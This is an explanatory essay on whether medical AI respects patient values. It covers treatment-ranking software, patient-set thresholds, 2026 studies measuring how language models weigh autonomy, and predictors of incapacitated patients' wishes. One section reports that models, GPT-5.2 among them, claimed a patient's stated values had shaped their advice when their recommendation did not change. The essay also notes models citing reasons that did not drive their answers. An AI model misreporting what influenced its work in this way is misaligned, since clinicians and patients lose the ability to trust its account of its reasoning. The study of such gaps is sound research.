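The bioethicist Rosalind McDougall raised a related problem with Watson for Oncology, an IBM system that sorted cancer treatments into green, amber and red groups. It ranked them by how long patients survived without disease. Some people with terminal cancer would choose comfort over another round of chemotherapy, so the ranking could be wrong for them. McDougall also worried that neither doctor nor patient would notice that the ranking depended on a goal, because the top treatment would seem to be simply the correct answer. She feared that software would bring back the "doctor knows best" paternalism that medicine had spent decades moving away from.

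McDougall didn't think it was enough that the patient is free to choose the amber option, since the patient would still be reacting to a list based on somebody else's priorities. She wanted "value-flexible" systems, which would rank the treatments by the patient's own goals and prompt the doctor to ask about them.

Di Nucci, in *Should we be afraid of medical AI?*, objects that Watson only advises, while the doctor and patient still decide. He adds that the danger isn't new, because doctors have always been able to pressure patients by the way they give advice. He also thinks machine learning is well suited to personal recommendations, and better placed to make them than an overworked oncologist. McDougall's view is close to his on that point. In *No we shouldn't be afraid of medical AI* (2019), she replies that she had described opportunities as well as risks.

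Advising is different from deciding, but the difference gives patients limited protection. People tend to defer to automated advice (automation bias), which weakens the distinction, and a green label is harder to ignore than a table of survival rates.

Di Nucci's last objection, which is harder to answer, is that advice might become opaque and stop being purely medical if software mixed a patient's wishes into its calculations. A doctor who saw a drug ranked second couldn't tell whether it worked less well or whether the software had marked it down for causing nausea. One possible remedy is to keep the probability separate from the weights, as the threshold formula does. Software could display both and let the doctor change the weights to see whether the ranking changes.

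In *Watson, autonomy and value flexibility*, Debrabander and Mertes (2021) propose testing part of this dispute using value congruence, a measure from research on patient decision aids. It measures how well the option a patient chooses fits what that patient cares about. A trial could compare patients whose doctors used the system with those whose doctors didn't. If more of the patients who wanted comfort ended up on chemotherapy in the first group, McDougall's fear would be justified.

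### Letting the patient set the threshold

In 2022 the philosophers Jonathan Birch and Kathleen Creel and two colleagues made a similar case about software that reads scans. Stanford HAI, the AI institute where Creel was a fellow, describes the underlying choice as one between the risk of an unnecessary procedure and the risk of missing a serious condition. A developer of breast-screening software can show the probability of cancer, or can apply a built-in threshold and show only a recommendation. Birch and colleagues reject the second design because it ignores how each patient weighs those risks.

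They would accept two other designs. The software could give the clinician a probability to interpret in light of the patient's values, or it could apply a threshold based on those values and leave the clinician to confirm or overrule the result. They suggest learning the patient's values through a questionnaire before the scan, like the ones financial advisers use to assess an investor's risk tolerance.

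Birch and colleagues accept that this would be hard to do well. A questionnaire's wording can sway the answers. Many patients have never heard of overdiagnosis, which means finding a cancer that would never have caused trouble, so they can't weigh it against a missed cancer. Others have no clear preference, so the software needs a default threshold for them. This means the developer or hospital still makes the value judgement for everyone who leaves the form blank, possibly including the patients with the least time or medical knowledge.

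The probability may also be less exact than it looks. If the model had learned from too few patients like this one, the estimate for the nodule might have to be a range, such as 15% to 35%. The advice to the patients with thresholds of 10% and 40% would stay the same, but a patient with a threshold of 20% would have no clear answer.

Letting patients move the threshold also raises a problem of justice, because a patient who wants a biopsy at a 2% chance of cancer takes up staff and equipment that someone with a 30% chance may need sooner. A public screening programme probably has to limit how far patients can move the threshold, but it can still tell them what the limit is. Some researchers have proposed labels that would disclose such choices.

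### Measuring what a patient wants

Yu and colleagues describe the main methods decision analysts use to turn preferences into utilities. The simplest is to ask the patient to rate a state of health on a scale, such as 1 to 10. This is quick, but unlike real treatment decisions, it doesn't involve giving anything up or taking a risk.

In a time trade-off, the patient chooses between a longer life in poor health and a shorter one in good health. Somebody who values ten years of breathlessness and eight healthy years equally gives breathlessness a utility of 8/10, or 0.8.

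In the standard gamble, the patient chooses between living with the breathlessness for certain and a gamble that leads to full health with probability *p* and death with probability 1 − *p*. The interviewer varies *p* until the patient has no preference. If full health counts as 1 and death as 0, the gamble is worth *p* on average, so a patient who has no preference when *p* is 0.9 has given breathlessness a utility of 0.9. The same person can give different answers to the two methods, partly because their answer to the gamble also depends on how they feel about risking death.

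Differences of this size can reverse a recommendation. Suppose the first patient with the nodule gives these utilities: 0.80 for a cancer found by an immediate biopsy, 0.53 for a cancer found after a delay, 0.97 for an unnecessary biopsy and 1.00 for a harmless scar left alone. The benefit of an immediate biopsy is then 0.27 (0.80 − 0.53) and the harm is 0.03 (1.00 − 0.97), which gives the ratio of 9 to 1. If the patient had put the unnecessary biopsy at 0.90, the harm would be 0.10 and the threshold would rise from 10% to 27%. At a 25% chance of cancer, the advice would change from biopsy to waiting.

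Yu and colleagues warn that answers also depend on how the interviewer frames the question. A patient may respond differently to a 90% chance of survival and a 10% chance of death. The interviews take time that clinics don't have, so analysts often use average utilities from population surveys. Those averages are reasonable for planning a national screening programme, but applying them to one patient has the same problem as using a fixed threshold. *Decision-making in the diagnosis of tuberculous meningitis* reports no consensus on how best to set a threshold, even for clinicians.

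For a single decision, though, the doctor rarely needs an exact utility. At a 25% chance of cancer, the biopsy is the better choice if the benefit of finding a cancer is more than three times the harm of a needless biopsy. Among four patients with nodules like this one, about one has cancer and three don't, so the doctor can ask the 74-year-old whether finding a cancer now would be worth three needless biopsies. An immediate yes or no is precise enough, and the doctor needs the longer interview only if the patient hesitates.

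## Do current models act on what a patient wants?

Suppose the 74-year-old replies that finding a cancer now would not be worth three needless biopsies. If the chance of cancer is 25%, a language model that had recommended a biopsy should now recommend waiting. Two studies from 2026 give the most direct evidence on whether current models do this. One inferred models' priorities from their choices in difficult cases and found that several gave the patient's wishes very little weight. The other added patients' own statements to a case. The models always reported taking these into account but changed their advice only moderately.

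### Fifty cases that divide doctors

*What Does the AI Doctor Value?* (Chandak, Alkin and colleagues, 2026) introduces ValuePrism, a test built from 50 short cases. Each case offers two courses of action that a reasonable doctor could recommend, and either choice sacrifices something. In a psychiatric emergency, for example, the doctor can hold a patient in hospital against their will or let them leave. The researchers tagged the hold as promoting beneficence and nonmaleficence and violating autonomy and justice.

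GPT-5.2, one of the models tested, drafted the cases from dilemmas in the medical literature. Physicians reviewed 110 drafts, rejected 60 and edited 24 of the 50 they kept. Twelve models answered each case ten times in the role of an experienced physician, and 25 American physicians answered each case once. Neither group saw the tags.

The physicians often disagreed. In 24 of the 50 cases, neither option received more than 70% of their votes. By contrast, when asked repeatedly, the typical model gave the same recommendation at least nine times out of ten in about four-fifths of the cases, and its answers were no more likely to vary on the cases that divided the physicians. When the researchers removed the instruction to pick an option, 99% of responses still recommended one.

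A patient who asks the same question twice should get the same advice. A model that picked answers at random in proportion to doctors' votes would not be following anyone's wishes. Consistency becomes a problem if the model's own priorities determine the answer regardless of what the patient wants, so it matters what those priorities are.

### Inferring priorities from choices

Chandak and colleagues inferred the models' values from their choices rather than asking about them, because stated values can differ from behaviour in both models and doctors. Each option scores +1 on a principle it promotes, −1 on one it violates and 0 on one it doesn't affect. For case *i* and principle *v*, the difference Δ is the first option's score minus the second's. If letting the psychiatric patient leave has the opposite scores to the hold, the hold's score minus the alternative's is +2 for beneficence and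 nonmaleficence and −2 for autonomy and justice.

A logistic regression then finds the four weights *w* that best predict one decision-maker's choices over all 50 cases:

$$\ln\frac{p_i}{1-p_i}=w_A\Delta_{i,A}+w_B\Delta_{i,B}+w_N\Delta_{i,N}+w_J\Delta_{i,J}$$

Here *p* is the share of answers that choose the first option. The left side is zero when the answers split evenly and rises as the first option becomes more popular. A large *w*_A means that the decision-maker tends to choose whichever option respects the patient's wishes, even at some cost to the other principles. The researchers turned the weights into shares that add up to 100%:

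$$\pi_v=\frac{e^{w_v/T}}{\sum_u e^{w_u/T}}$$

The constant *T* controls how far apart the shares are. It was set at 0.262 because that value best recovered the known priorities of 500 simulated decision-makers.

Assuming the two options have opposite tags, the published shares imply a probability of choosing the psychiatric hold of about 76% under GPT-5.2's weights and about 46% under the physicians' combined weights. GPT-5.2 rarely varies its answer to any one case, so its 76% is best read as a tendency across many cases with the same conflict.

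| Decision-maker | Autonomy | Beneficence | Nonmaleficence | Justice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 physicians combined | 43.7% | 28.6% | 14.8% | 12.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 31.2% | 35.5% | 22.2% | 11.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 20.5% | 21.8% | 52.6% | 5.1% |
| Perplexity Sonar Pro | 12.8% | 16.1% | 32.0% | 39.1% |
| Grok 4 | 8.1% | 43.1% | 8.5% | 40.3% |
| Kimi K2 | 6.9% | 58.5% | 16.9% | 17.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 6.1% | 67.6% | 12.1% | 14.2% |

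Eight of the 12 models fell within the physicians' range, meaning their priorities were no further from the combined profile than those of 95% of individual physicians. The other four (Sonar Pro, Grok 4, Kimi K2 and GPT-5.2) each gave autonomy between 6% and 13% of the weight, while the physicians gave it 44%.

All 12 models, not just those four, gave autonomy less weight than the physicians did as a group. GLM 4.6 and Llama 4 Maverick also gave it only 11% and 13%, below the lowest figure for any individual physician (17%), but they passed because the rest of their profiles were closer to the physicians'. The physicians were volunteers recruited mainly through American academic hospitals, and doctors elsewhere might weigh a patient's wishes differently.

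A newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol, was tested in July 2026. Its weight on autonomy was 12%, about twice that of GPT-5.2. This was just inside the physicians' range but still below every physician on the panel. Its usual recommendation differed from GPT-5.2's in six of the 50 cases. A hospital that had checked the older model would therefore need to check again after the update.

### How much depends on the tags?

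The weights depend on the tags, and tagging takes judgement. Eight physicians retagged the cases without seeing the original tags, two or three working independently on each case. Pairs of physicians agreed on only 59% of the tags. They disagreed mostly about whether an option affected a principle at all, and less often about whether the option promoted or violated that principle.

Chandak and colleagues then recalculated the priorities, changing a tag only where a majority of the new raters had picked a different one. Changing just 38 of the 400 tags gave six of the 12 models a new top priority. Only two of the 12 kept all four principles in the same order. This evidence is therefore too weak to show that avoiding harm is Claude's top priority or that doing good is GPT-5.2's.

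The comparison with physicians held up better. Gemini 3 Pro and Mistral Large were still closest to the panel, and GPT-5.2, Grok 4 and Sonar Pro were still furthest from it. The low weight on autonomy also looks fairly secure. When the researchers erased 30% of the meaningful tags at random, the models' autonomy figures changed by an average of 4.6 percentage points, while the four outlying models were more than 30 points below the physicians. But real disagreements between physicians aren't random, so this result is reassuring but not conclusive.

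### One model's priorities for every patient

The 12 models differed from one another about as much as the physicians did. A patient who could consult all of them would get a range of views, but most patients will use whichever one their hospital or phone provides. Chandak and colleagues call the result a "deployment monoculture". A doctor who tends to overrule patients affects only his own patients, who can seek a second opinion, but a model with the same tendency could affect everyone who relies on it. They would not learn from its answer that another model might have advised the opposite. Some researchers have therefore proposed consulting panels of models.

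Patients would get no warning from the models' written answers either. The models usually discussed the principles on both sides of a dilemma, covering on average 86% of those relevant to each option, and then chose the same side as before.

A default matters less if the patient can easily change it. The researchers tested this indirectly in three models by rewriting the phrases that expressed values in each case. Rewording a phrase without changing its meaning altered fewer than 9% of answers, compared with 3% when they ran the original again. Reversing its meaning, for instance by making a patient who preferred one treatment prefer the other, altered 23%, so the models were responding to more than the wording. About three-quarters of the answers stayed the same, but other considerations in the case could have outweighed the reversed phrase, so the experiment doesn't show how many should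 have changed.

### Adding the patient's own words

Basu (2026), in *The Value Sensitivity Gap*, tested the effect of patients' preferences more directly. He used two cases drawn from the notes of care workers who served patients on Medicaid, the American public insurance programme for people on low incomes. One patient was having chemotherapy and had no regular doctor. The other had chest discomfort, anxiety and a substance use disorder. He wrote 13 versions of each case. Twelve included a statement in the patient's voice, such as a preference for the safest option or for living as long as possible despite side effects, and one stated no preference. Four models each answered every version once, for a total of 104 trials.

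Each model rated the intensity of its own recommendation from 1 (most conservative) to 5 (most aggressive). Basu's sensitivity index compares the rating after a statement, *A*_c, with the rating when the patient stated no preference, *A*₀:

$$\text{index}=\frac{|A_c-A_0|}{4}$$

The 4 is the largest change the scale allows. For eight of the statements, he also decided in advance whether the intensity should rise or fall.

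| Model | Intensity with no stated preference | Average change in points | Share of largest possible change | Moved in the expected direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.0 | 1.1 | 27% | 8 of 8 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 2.0 | 0.7 | 18% | 6 of 8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.5 | 0.6 | 16% | 6 of 8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2.0 | 0.5 | 13% | 5 of 8 |

The largest possible shift on the paper's index is four points, so these changes of 0.5 to 1.1 points are about 13% to 27% of it. The paper gives 3% to 7%, which seems to come from dividing by four twice.

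Even the 13% to 27% range probably understates how responsive the models were. A model that starts at 2 can drop by only one point, so none of them could have moved the full four points from where they started. Four of the statements were also about wanting more options or a simpler plan, which gives a model no clear reason to change the intensity of treatment. Without them, the range is roughly 17% to 30%. Some individual changes were large. Claude and Gemini both moved up two points out of a possible three when the patient wanted to live as long as possible whatever the burden, but Gemini did not move at all when the patient cared more about quality of life than length.

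### Saying so and doing so

In every trial where the patient stated values, all four models reported acknowledging them. Three of the four also reported every time that those values had influenced the recommendation. GPT-5.2 reported this even when the patient said cost was no concern, even though that statement did not change its intensity rating in either case. Basu calls this gap a form of misalignment, because a doctor who reads that the model considered the patient's wishes may assume the advice reflects them.

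The 100% figure is weaker evidence of influence than it seems. The instructions told the models to work the patient's preferences into their reasoning, and the acknowledgement was a true-or-false box in a form they had to fill in. A model could tick it without changing anything else in its answer. DeepSeek-R1 was the only model that ever denied being influenced, yet its advice changed the most. The deletion tests of models' stated reasons support the same conclusion. To check whether a preference made a difference, a doctor could rerun the case with the opposite preference and compare the recommendations.

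The experiment is too small to rank the models, with only two cases and one run of each version. No clinician checked the intensity ratings. A model could have changed its recommendation from a drug to counselling and still rated both as 2, or changed the rating without changing anything the patient would notice.

### Six ways of asking

Basu also tried six changes to the instructions, using GPT-5.2 and the heart case alone:

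| Change to the instructions | Share of largest possible change | Moved in the expected direction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17% | 4 of 8 |
| List the patient's values first | 15% | 4 of 8 |
| Score each option against several criteria | 23% | 5 of 8 |
| Describe the advice for a patient with opposite values | 23% | 4 of 8 |
| Follow worked examples | 23% | 4 of 8 |
| Have a second pass review the advice | 17% | 4 of 8 |
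| Report its own default leanings first | 23% | 5 of 8 |

None of the gains was statistically significant, and the improvement in direction was only one extra statement out of eight. Scoring the options and reporting default leanings, an idea taken from the proposed "Values In the Model" labels, performed best. Asking the model to list the patient's values did not help.

The second-pass review could not have affected the model's ratings, because a separate prompt criticised the recommendation but nobody passed the criticism back to the model that had made it. The model received the same instructions as before, and two of its 13 ratings still changed, which gives a measure of chance variation. The other five remedies changed between two and five ratings each, so some or all of their apparent effect could be chance. Basu suggests that developers may have to change how they train models instead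 of relying on prompts. This is plausible, but the experiment is too small to rule prompts out.

### How far should the advice move?

Nobody has established how much a model's recommendations should change with patients' preferences. Under the threshold model, a difference in preferences should change the recommendation only when the probability of disease lies between the two patients' thresholds. The two patients with a lung nodule had thresholds of 10% and 40%, so an AI model should give them opposite advice at a 25% chance of cancer. At 3% it should tell both to wait, and at 80% it should recommend a biopsy to both.

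A good model would reverse its advice in cases where the patient's preference ought to decide and leave it alone in others, so the average change across all cases would look modest. A fair test needs specialists to say beforehand which cases are which. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) suggests another approach. It infers from a model's choices, including medical diagnoses, how the model weighs a missed disease against a false alarm. It then tells the model to use different weights and checks whether its choices change accordingly.

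A patient is free to refuse an operation that would almost certainly help, and a doctor can respect the refusal while still recommending the operation. A test that records only the recommendation would count that doctor as unresponsive to the patient's wishes. It could also reward a model for sycophancy (telling users what they seem to want to hear) if the model dropped sound advice as soon as the patient sounded reluctant.

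*The Influence of Patient Persona and Affective Framing on Management Recommendations* (Narayan, Mariajoseph and colleagues, 2026) tested this with the cases of 67 real patients who had an unruptured brain aneurysm, a bulge in an artery that may burst. Surgeons can treat an aneurysm, at some risk, or watch it, and the evidence is often finely balanced. A hospital team of specialists had recommended watching 49 of the patients and treating 18. The researchers gave each case to Claude Opus 4.6, ChatGPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Pro in four versions: a doctor's summary, the same facts in the patient's voice, and two more in the patient's voice, one adding a fear of treatment and the other a fear of going without it.

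Between 78% and 97% of the definite recommendations stayed the same from one version to the next. When fear changed a recommendation, it moved the advice away from the specialists' decision 18 times and towards it 10 times. Moving away wasn't necessarily a mistake, since a patient's fear of surgery could be a good reason to watch an aneurysm that the team would have treated.

ChatGPT's advice did not consistently follow the patient's fear of treatment. When the patient was afraid, its advice switched from treating to watching in four cases and from watching to treating in five. Claude became non-committal in ten cases where it had previously recommended treatment. That could be a reasonable way to return the decision to the patient, or it could leave a frightened person without the advice they asked for.

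### When the patient is the one asking

Retelling the case in the patient's voice changed some of the advice, even when the retelling didn't mention fear. ChatGPT switched in seven cases from recommending clipping the aneurysm, which requires open surgery, to recommending coiling it, which doctors do through a thin tube in an artery, and never the reverse. Gemini made the same switch in six cases. The patient had stated no preference between the two procedures, so the models were responding to who seemed to be asking. A doctor who tests a chatbot with a clinical summary may therefore get different advice from a patient who describes the same aneurysm at home.

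Few studies have yet examined real patients using these tools, according to Dullabh, Zott and colleagues in *Integrating Generative AI Into Patient-Centered Clinical Decision Support*. *An LLM-based decision aid for collaborative decision-making in juvenile idiopathic arthritis* reports a small feasibility study of a tool that helps patients with childhood arthritis prepare for appointments. Specialists found that most of the tool's outputs acknowledged what patients had said acceptably, but agreement on its treatment recommendations was low. Some of this disagreement may be legitimate, because specialists also differ about how to treat the disease.

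Patients also don't usually state their preferences as clearly as they did in Basu's experiment, so a good adviser has to ask. Newer tests have begun to check whether models do. *When Pleasing the User Compromises Care* (2026) studies conversations in which a caregiver speaks for the patient, and it records separately whether the model mentions the patient's wishes and whether it tries to find out what they are. Under the scoring guide in *PatientAgentBench* (2026), a model that can't offer what the patient asked for should explain why and lay out the alternatives, instead of quietly substituting something else.

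### Other languages and other families

A bilingual patient could also get different advice depending on which language they type in. *Language and cultural prompts influence large language models' responses* reports that when the same description of depression was in English rather than Chinese, models rated it as more severe and were more likely to recommend a therapist.

It may be reasonable for a model's answers to vary with the language of the question. *Perspectives on Cross-Lingual Consistency in LLMs for Medical Questions* (2026) asked survey participants to consider two positions. The first was that answers should rest on science alone and be the same in every language, and the second was that language is part of a person's culture, so answers should fit that culture's medical practices. The threshold model could help reconcile them. The chance that a treatment will work shouldn't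 depend on the language of the question, but the weight a person gives to its harms and benefits may well differ between cultures, and also between members of the same family.

Developers can train a model towards one country's norms. Jin, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *A Human-Centric Pipeline for Aligning Large Language Models with Chinese Medical Ethics*, built a test from 260 Chinese medical, ethical and legal sources. A small model they trained for this setting did better than much larger ones on the test's core ethical tasks. This shows that training can shift the priorities a model expresses, but a national standard is an average and may not suit a particular patient.

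Some people also express their wishes indirectly. *CCBENCH* (2026) tests whether models pick up on cultural norms that a user only hints at. Its Chinese personas may leave the final decision to a senior relative. They may also avoid disagreeing aloud and then not follow the treatment plan, so a model that waited for an explicit objection would wrongly assume they had agreed.

Guessing a patient's wishes from their nationality would be a poor substitute for asking. Allen, Levy and Wilkinson (2026) note in *Empowering Patient Autonomy* that Western patients also tend to make medical decisions together with family and friends, despite what Western theories of autonomy assume. A woman who writes to a chatbot in Chinese may want her son to make the decision, or she may be using the chatbot because she doesn't want him to make it.

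## Can an AI predict the wishes of a patient who cannot speak?

An unconscious patient can't correct a model that has misread their wishes. *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) begins with the case of S, a 26-year-old woman whose heart stops at home. Doctors restart it, but her brain has gone too long without oxygen. Six months later she is in a persistent vegetative state, which means she shows no sign of awareness, and artificial feeding keeps her alive. She left no instructions, and her husband and parents strongly disagree about whether she would want the feeding to continue.

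Tests can show how unlikely S is to recover, but not whether she would have thought a small chance worth waiting for. Several researchers have proposed using software to predict what patients like her would have wanted.

### Deciding as the patient would have

When patients can't decide for themselves, somebody else has to, usually a close relative. In many countries this person, called a surrogate, should use substituted judgement and may not simply do what they think best. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* divides substituted judgement into a factual question about what the patient would decide if they were able to, and a moral claim that following that decision is the right thing to do.

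*From inferring preferences to enabling choice* (Funer and Hempeler, 2026) describes the usual standards for making decisions on a patient's behalf. Surrogates should first follow any wishes the patient expressed in advance, ideally in a written advance directive. If there are none, they should use substituted judgement, which means working out what the patient would probably have wanted from the patient's values and past choices. If they know nothing about those values or choices, they should do what is best for the patient. Between a quarter and a third of adults in hospital can't decide for themselves when an important decision comes up, and many of them have no directive or have one too vague to help.

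### How often relatives guess correctly

Researchers test how well relatives predict a patient's wishes by describing an imaginary illness to both. The patient says which treatments they would want, and the relative separately predicts the answers. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (2006) combined 16 such studies, with 2,595 pairs, and found that relatives were right 68% of the time. Relatives whom the patient had chosen as surrogates did no better than next of kin, and earlier conversations about the patient's wishes didn't help. *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia*, a later review, gives a similar median of 71%, with results ranging from 33% to 100%. But at least two of its studies found that relatives were more accurate after hearing the patient discuss these matters.

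*Artificial intelligence and medical futility* describes surrogates as no more reliable than chance. That is too harsh if chance means tossing a coin, but 68% can also sound better than it is, because most people want the same thing in some situations. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers: informed consent in hypothetical acute stroke scenarios* asked 200 pairs about a drug that dissolves clots. Relatives predicted the patient's answer correctly 96% of the time. But 97.5% of the patients wanted the drug, so somebody who had never met them could have done slightly better by always guessing yes. A statistic called kappa corrects for this:

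$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Here *p*ₒ is the observed agreement, 0.96, and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected if relatives gave the same mix of answers at random, 0.951. Kappa is therefore only 0.18, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. Software that predicts patients' wishes also needs to be checked against chance agreement.

### Predicting from similar people

In *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (2007), Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler proposed asking what people like the patient would want. In their example, a well-educated 70-year-old Native American man with severe Alzheimer's disease develops pneumonia. A doctor enters these facts into a computer, which looks up the preferences of similar people and estimates how likely the man is to want antibiotics. If 90% of similar people would refuse antibiotics, he probably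 would too.

The researchers didn't have enough data to build this, so they tested a simple rule based on surveys of Americans. It predicts that a patient wants life-saving treatment if there is at least a 1% chance that they will be able to reason, remember and communicate afterwards. In scenarios from the earlier studies, the rule was right 78.5% of the time and relatives were right 78.4% of the time. Knowing the patient gave relatives no measurable advantage over a rule that used no information about the individual. These scenarios were probably easier than most, since relatives were right only 68% of the time overall.

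Annette Rid and David Wendler developed the idea into a full proposal, the patient preference predictor, in 2014. A large survey would record people's age, education, religion, health, values and relevant experiences, and ask which treatments they would want if they had various illnesses. A statistical model would learn which characteristics go with which choices. A doctor would enter S's characteristics and condition, and the model would give the probability that she would want the feeding to continue. The family and doctors could treat this as one more thing to discuss. Rid and Wendler also considered following the prediction unless the family objected, or unless there was a compelling reason to think it conflicted with the patient's values.

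Developers would have to decide what such a model should predict. A post on a BMJ blog about a planned resuscitation tool lists several options, including the resuscitation order a patient had, the order they would have wanted, and whether staff would attempt resuscitation. Substituted judgement requires predicting what the patient would have wanted, but hospital records are more likely to contain the others. A developer who used those instead would repeat the mistake made with the risk score that predicted the cost of care when hospitals wanted to know about health.

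### Predicting from the patient's own writing

Earp and colleagues, a group that includes Rid and Wendler, proposed a personalised version. It starts with an ordinary language model and trains it further on material by or about one person, a process called fine-tuning. This material could include:

- emails, blog posts and social media posts
- health records and transcripts of conversations with doctors
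- answers to questions about treatment, or choices in games designed to reveal what the person would trade for what
- relatives' answers about the patient, if other material is missing

Developers could train the model on the medical material more often than on, say, the person's shopping history, to give the medical material more influence. The family could then ask the model about their decision. It would predict which treatment the patient would want, how much they would want their family involved, and how strong and certain these preferences were. A predictor based on similar people might predict that most young women like S would refuse further feeding, while the personalised one might predict that S herself would have wanted it.

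### How accurate are the predictions?

The main test so far used the first approach, with some personal information added. In *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025), Starke and colleagues used survey data from 1,811 older people in Switzerland to predict whether each would want resuscitation if their heart or breathing stopped. One model used only demographic data, another used information likely to be in health records, and a third added more about personal preferences. The best accuracy on people left out of training was 70.6%, and all three models predicted more accurately than the participants' partners.

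In *I Wish I Knew*, Meier, Wieczorek and colleagues (2025) studied 667 people from the same Swiss survey whose partners also took part. Of these people, 63.3% wanted resuscitation. If the proportion was similar in the full sample, always guessing yes would have been right about 63% of the time, only about seven percentage points less than the best model's 70.6%.

In Meier and colleagues' group, 27.3% of partners gave the wrong answer about resuscitation, and others said they had no idea. The best model was wrong about 29.4% of the time, so its advantage seems to come mostly from answering when partners had no idea. That could still be useful, because those relatives most need help. Relatives can also be wrong without realising it, as more than 80% of the group thought they knew their partner's treatment wishes rather well or very well.

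The resuscitation question was about people in their current state of health, which is very different from S's condition. A closer question was whether they would refuse all life-prolonging measures if they lost the ability to decide and doctors thought they were unlikely to regain it. Here 94.6% said they would refuse, and 81.3% of partners predicted the answer correctly. Always guessing "refuse" would have been more accurate than the partners, but it would have been wrong about everyone who wanted to be kept alive, as S may have wanted.

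A personalised model might identify such people, but this remains untested. In April 2026, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues were still working on a prototype. *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which language models used interviews to predict people's attitudes and preferences with about 85% accuracy. Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, replies that those models had access to the interview as they answered. A fine-tuned model would have to rely on whatever it had retained from years of messages.

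Other evidence suggests that language models have trouble imitating unusual people. *Assessing the Human-Likeness of LLM-Driven Digital Twins in Simulating Health Care System Trust* (2025) had models imitate people answering a questionnaire about distrust of the health system. The models reproduced the main differences by age and gender, but avoided extreme answers and captured few of the subtler differences between individuals. *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026) found that models could imitate some stages of people's thinking about healthcare but differed systematically from people on consequential decisions. Neither study tested models fine-tuned on a patient's own writing, which might do better.

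It will also be hard to prove that any predictor works. Nobody can ask S whether a prediction is right, and a patient who recovers may have changed their mind because of the illness. Earp and colleagues suggest testing predictors on patients who are about to lose the ability to decide, and on healthy people's answers about imaginary illnesses. Researchers test relatives' predictions in the second way. But about 30% of patients change their end-of-life preferences in unpredictable ways, according to a review cited in *Artificial intelligence and medical futility*.

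### Does a correct guess respect the patient?

Suppose the software correctly predicts that S would refuse further feeding. The philosopher Annoni argues that acting on this prediction would still not respect her autonomy, because she never made the choice. Funer and Hempeler agree that a correct prediction differs from a choice she made herself. Someone who writes an advance directive is giving an instruction, which has moral weight beyond being good evidence of what they want.

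Earp and colleagues accept that autonomy involves more than getting the outcome one would have preferred. But a relative who uses substituted judgement is also guessing, so this objection to prediction applies to current practice too. It is a strong reason to prefer a directive to a prediction, but it does little to justify preferring a relative's guess to a more accurate one. One suggestion is for the software to draft a directive while the person is still well. The person could then correct and approve it, which would turn the prediction into a real choice.

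A second objection concerns the reasons behind the prediction. If S valued life at any cost because of her religion, it seems wrong to stop feeding her because other women in their twenties would refuse feeding. On the strictest version of this view, only reasons that S herself would have accepted should count. People could partly answer this objection by agreeing in advance to the use of such statistics, and Shalowitz and colleagues suggested letting them choose between a surrogate and a predictor in their directives. But someone who has left no directive probably hasn't made that choice either.

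Earp and colleagues designed the personalised predictor largely to meet this objection, but it may not do so. Starke and another critic, Jox, warned that a fine-tuned model could fall back on the views most common in its original training data. Earp and colleagues consider this a technical problem that developers can test for and fix. Until developers do, a family could receive a statistic about other people that looks like a finding about S.

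### Old messages and grieving relatives

Even a model that draws on the patient's own writing may learn the wrong things from it. People post on social media to impress others, and they change their minds. Marchegiani imagines Alice, a woman left brain-damaged and paralysed by a car crash. For most of her life she wrote that withdrawing life support was a sin, as her church taught. Recently she had told a close friend that she doubted this, while still telling her family it was a sin. A fine-tuned model would probably repeat the older view because it appears far more often. Giving more weight to private or recent messages wouldn't help much, since she expressed both views privately at about the same time.

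Earp and colleagues reply that relatives also rely on old conversations, and that people may present themselves in a flattering light in directives too. A model could include messages from the past few weeks, when the patient may not have spoken to their family. These are fair points about relatives in general, but in Alice's case the friend would know that the doubts were recent and sincere, and might say so if asked.

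Families may also trust the prediction too much. Marchegiani points out that a model trained on a person's messages could write "please just let me go" in that person's style, even if it had no evidence about what the person wanted. Developers could make it answer in neutral language, but the family might still give it too much authority. One of the main benefits Earp and colleagues hope for is that relatives will feel less alone with the decision, but that feeling could also make them less willing to question the software.

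In *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors*, 21 of 26 experienced surrogates supported the idea of using predictors, but surrogates wanted to control how treatment decisions were made. Some worried that hospitals might use predictions to deny expensive care. Automation bias can affect even people who don't intend to hand over the decision. This risk would be greatest if hospitals followed the prediction by default, because a relative who disagreed would have to argue against it. Some critics therefore say that a predictor should clearly outperform relatives before anyone uses it to challenge their judgement or settle a dispute like the one between S's husband and parents.

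### What could the family be told?

S's husband and parents would need some explanation of a prediction to decide how much weight to give it. With the predictor based on similar people, a doctor could truthfully say, "Most women of her age and background would refuse." But if her parents replied that S was unlike most women, they couldn't tell from this explanation whether the prediction allowed for that.

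A personalised model could give a more specific reason. In Earp and colleagues' example, the model cites a 1990 email in which a man called John wrote about a friend's father who could not communicate after a stroke. John said he would never want to be kept alive like that. Earp and colleagues say the family should treat the email as relevant but not decisive, and weigh it against everything else they know about him.

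However, the email might not be what led to the model's answer. Tests show that language models often cite facts whose removal doesn't change their answers. Fine-tuning makes this harder to check because it spreads the person's writing across the model's weights, and Marchegiani reports that there is no reliable way to trace an answer back to a particular message. The model might even invent the email, so the family should at least see the original.

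Marchegiani would replace the prediction with software that searches the patient's messages and shows relevant passages word for word, with their dates and sources, sorted into those for and against treatment. She argues that the family can read any clear evidence themselves, and that without such evidence the model can only guess. For Alice, the passages against treatment might include an email to her sister saying she "wouldn't want to live hooked up to machines". Those for treatment might include a message, sent when she was ill, about not wanting to leave her children alone.

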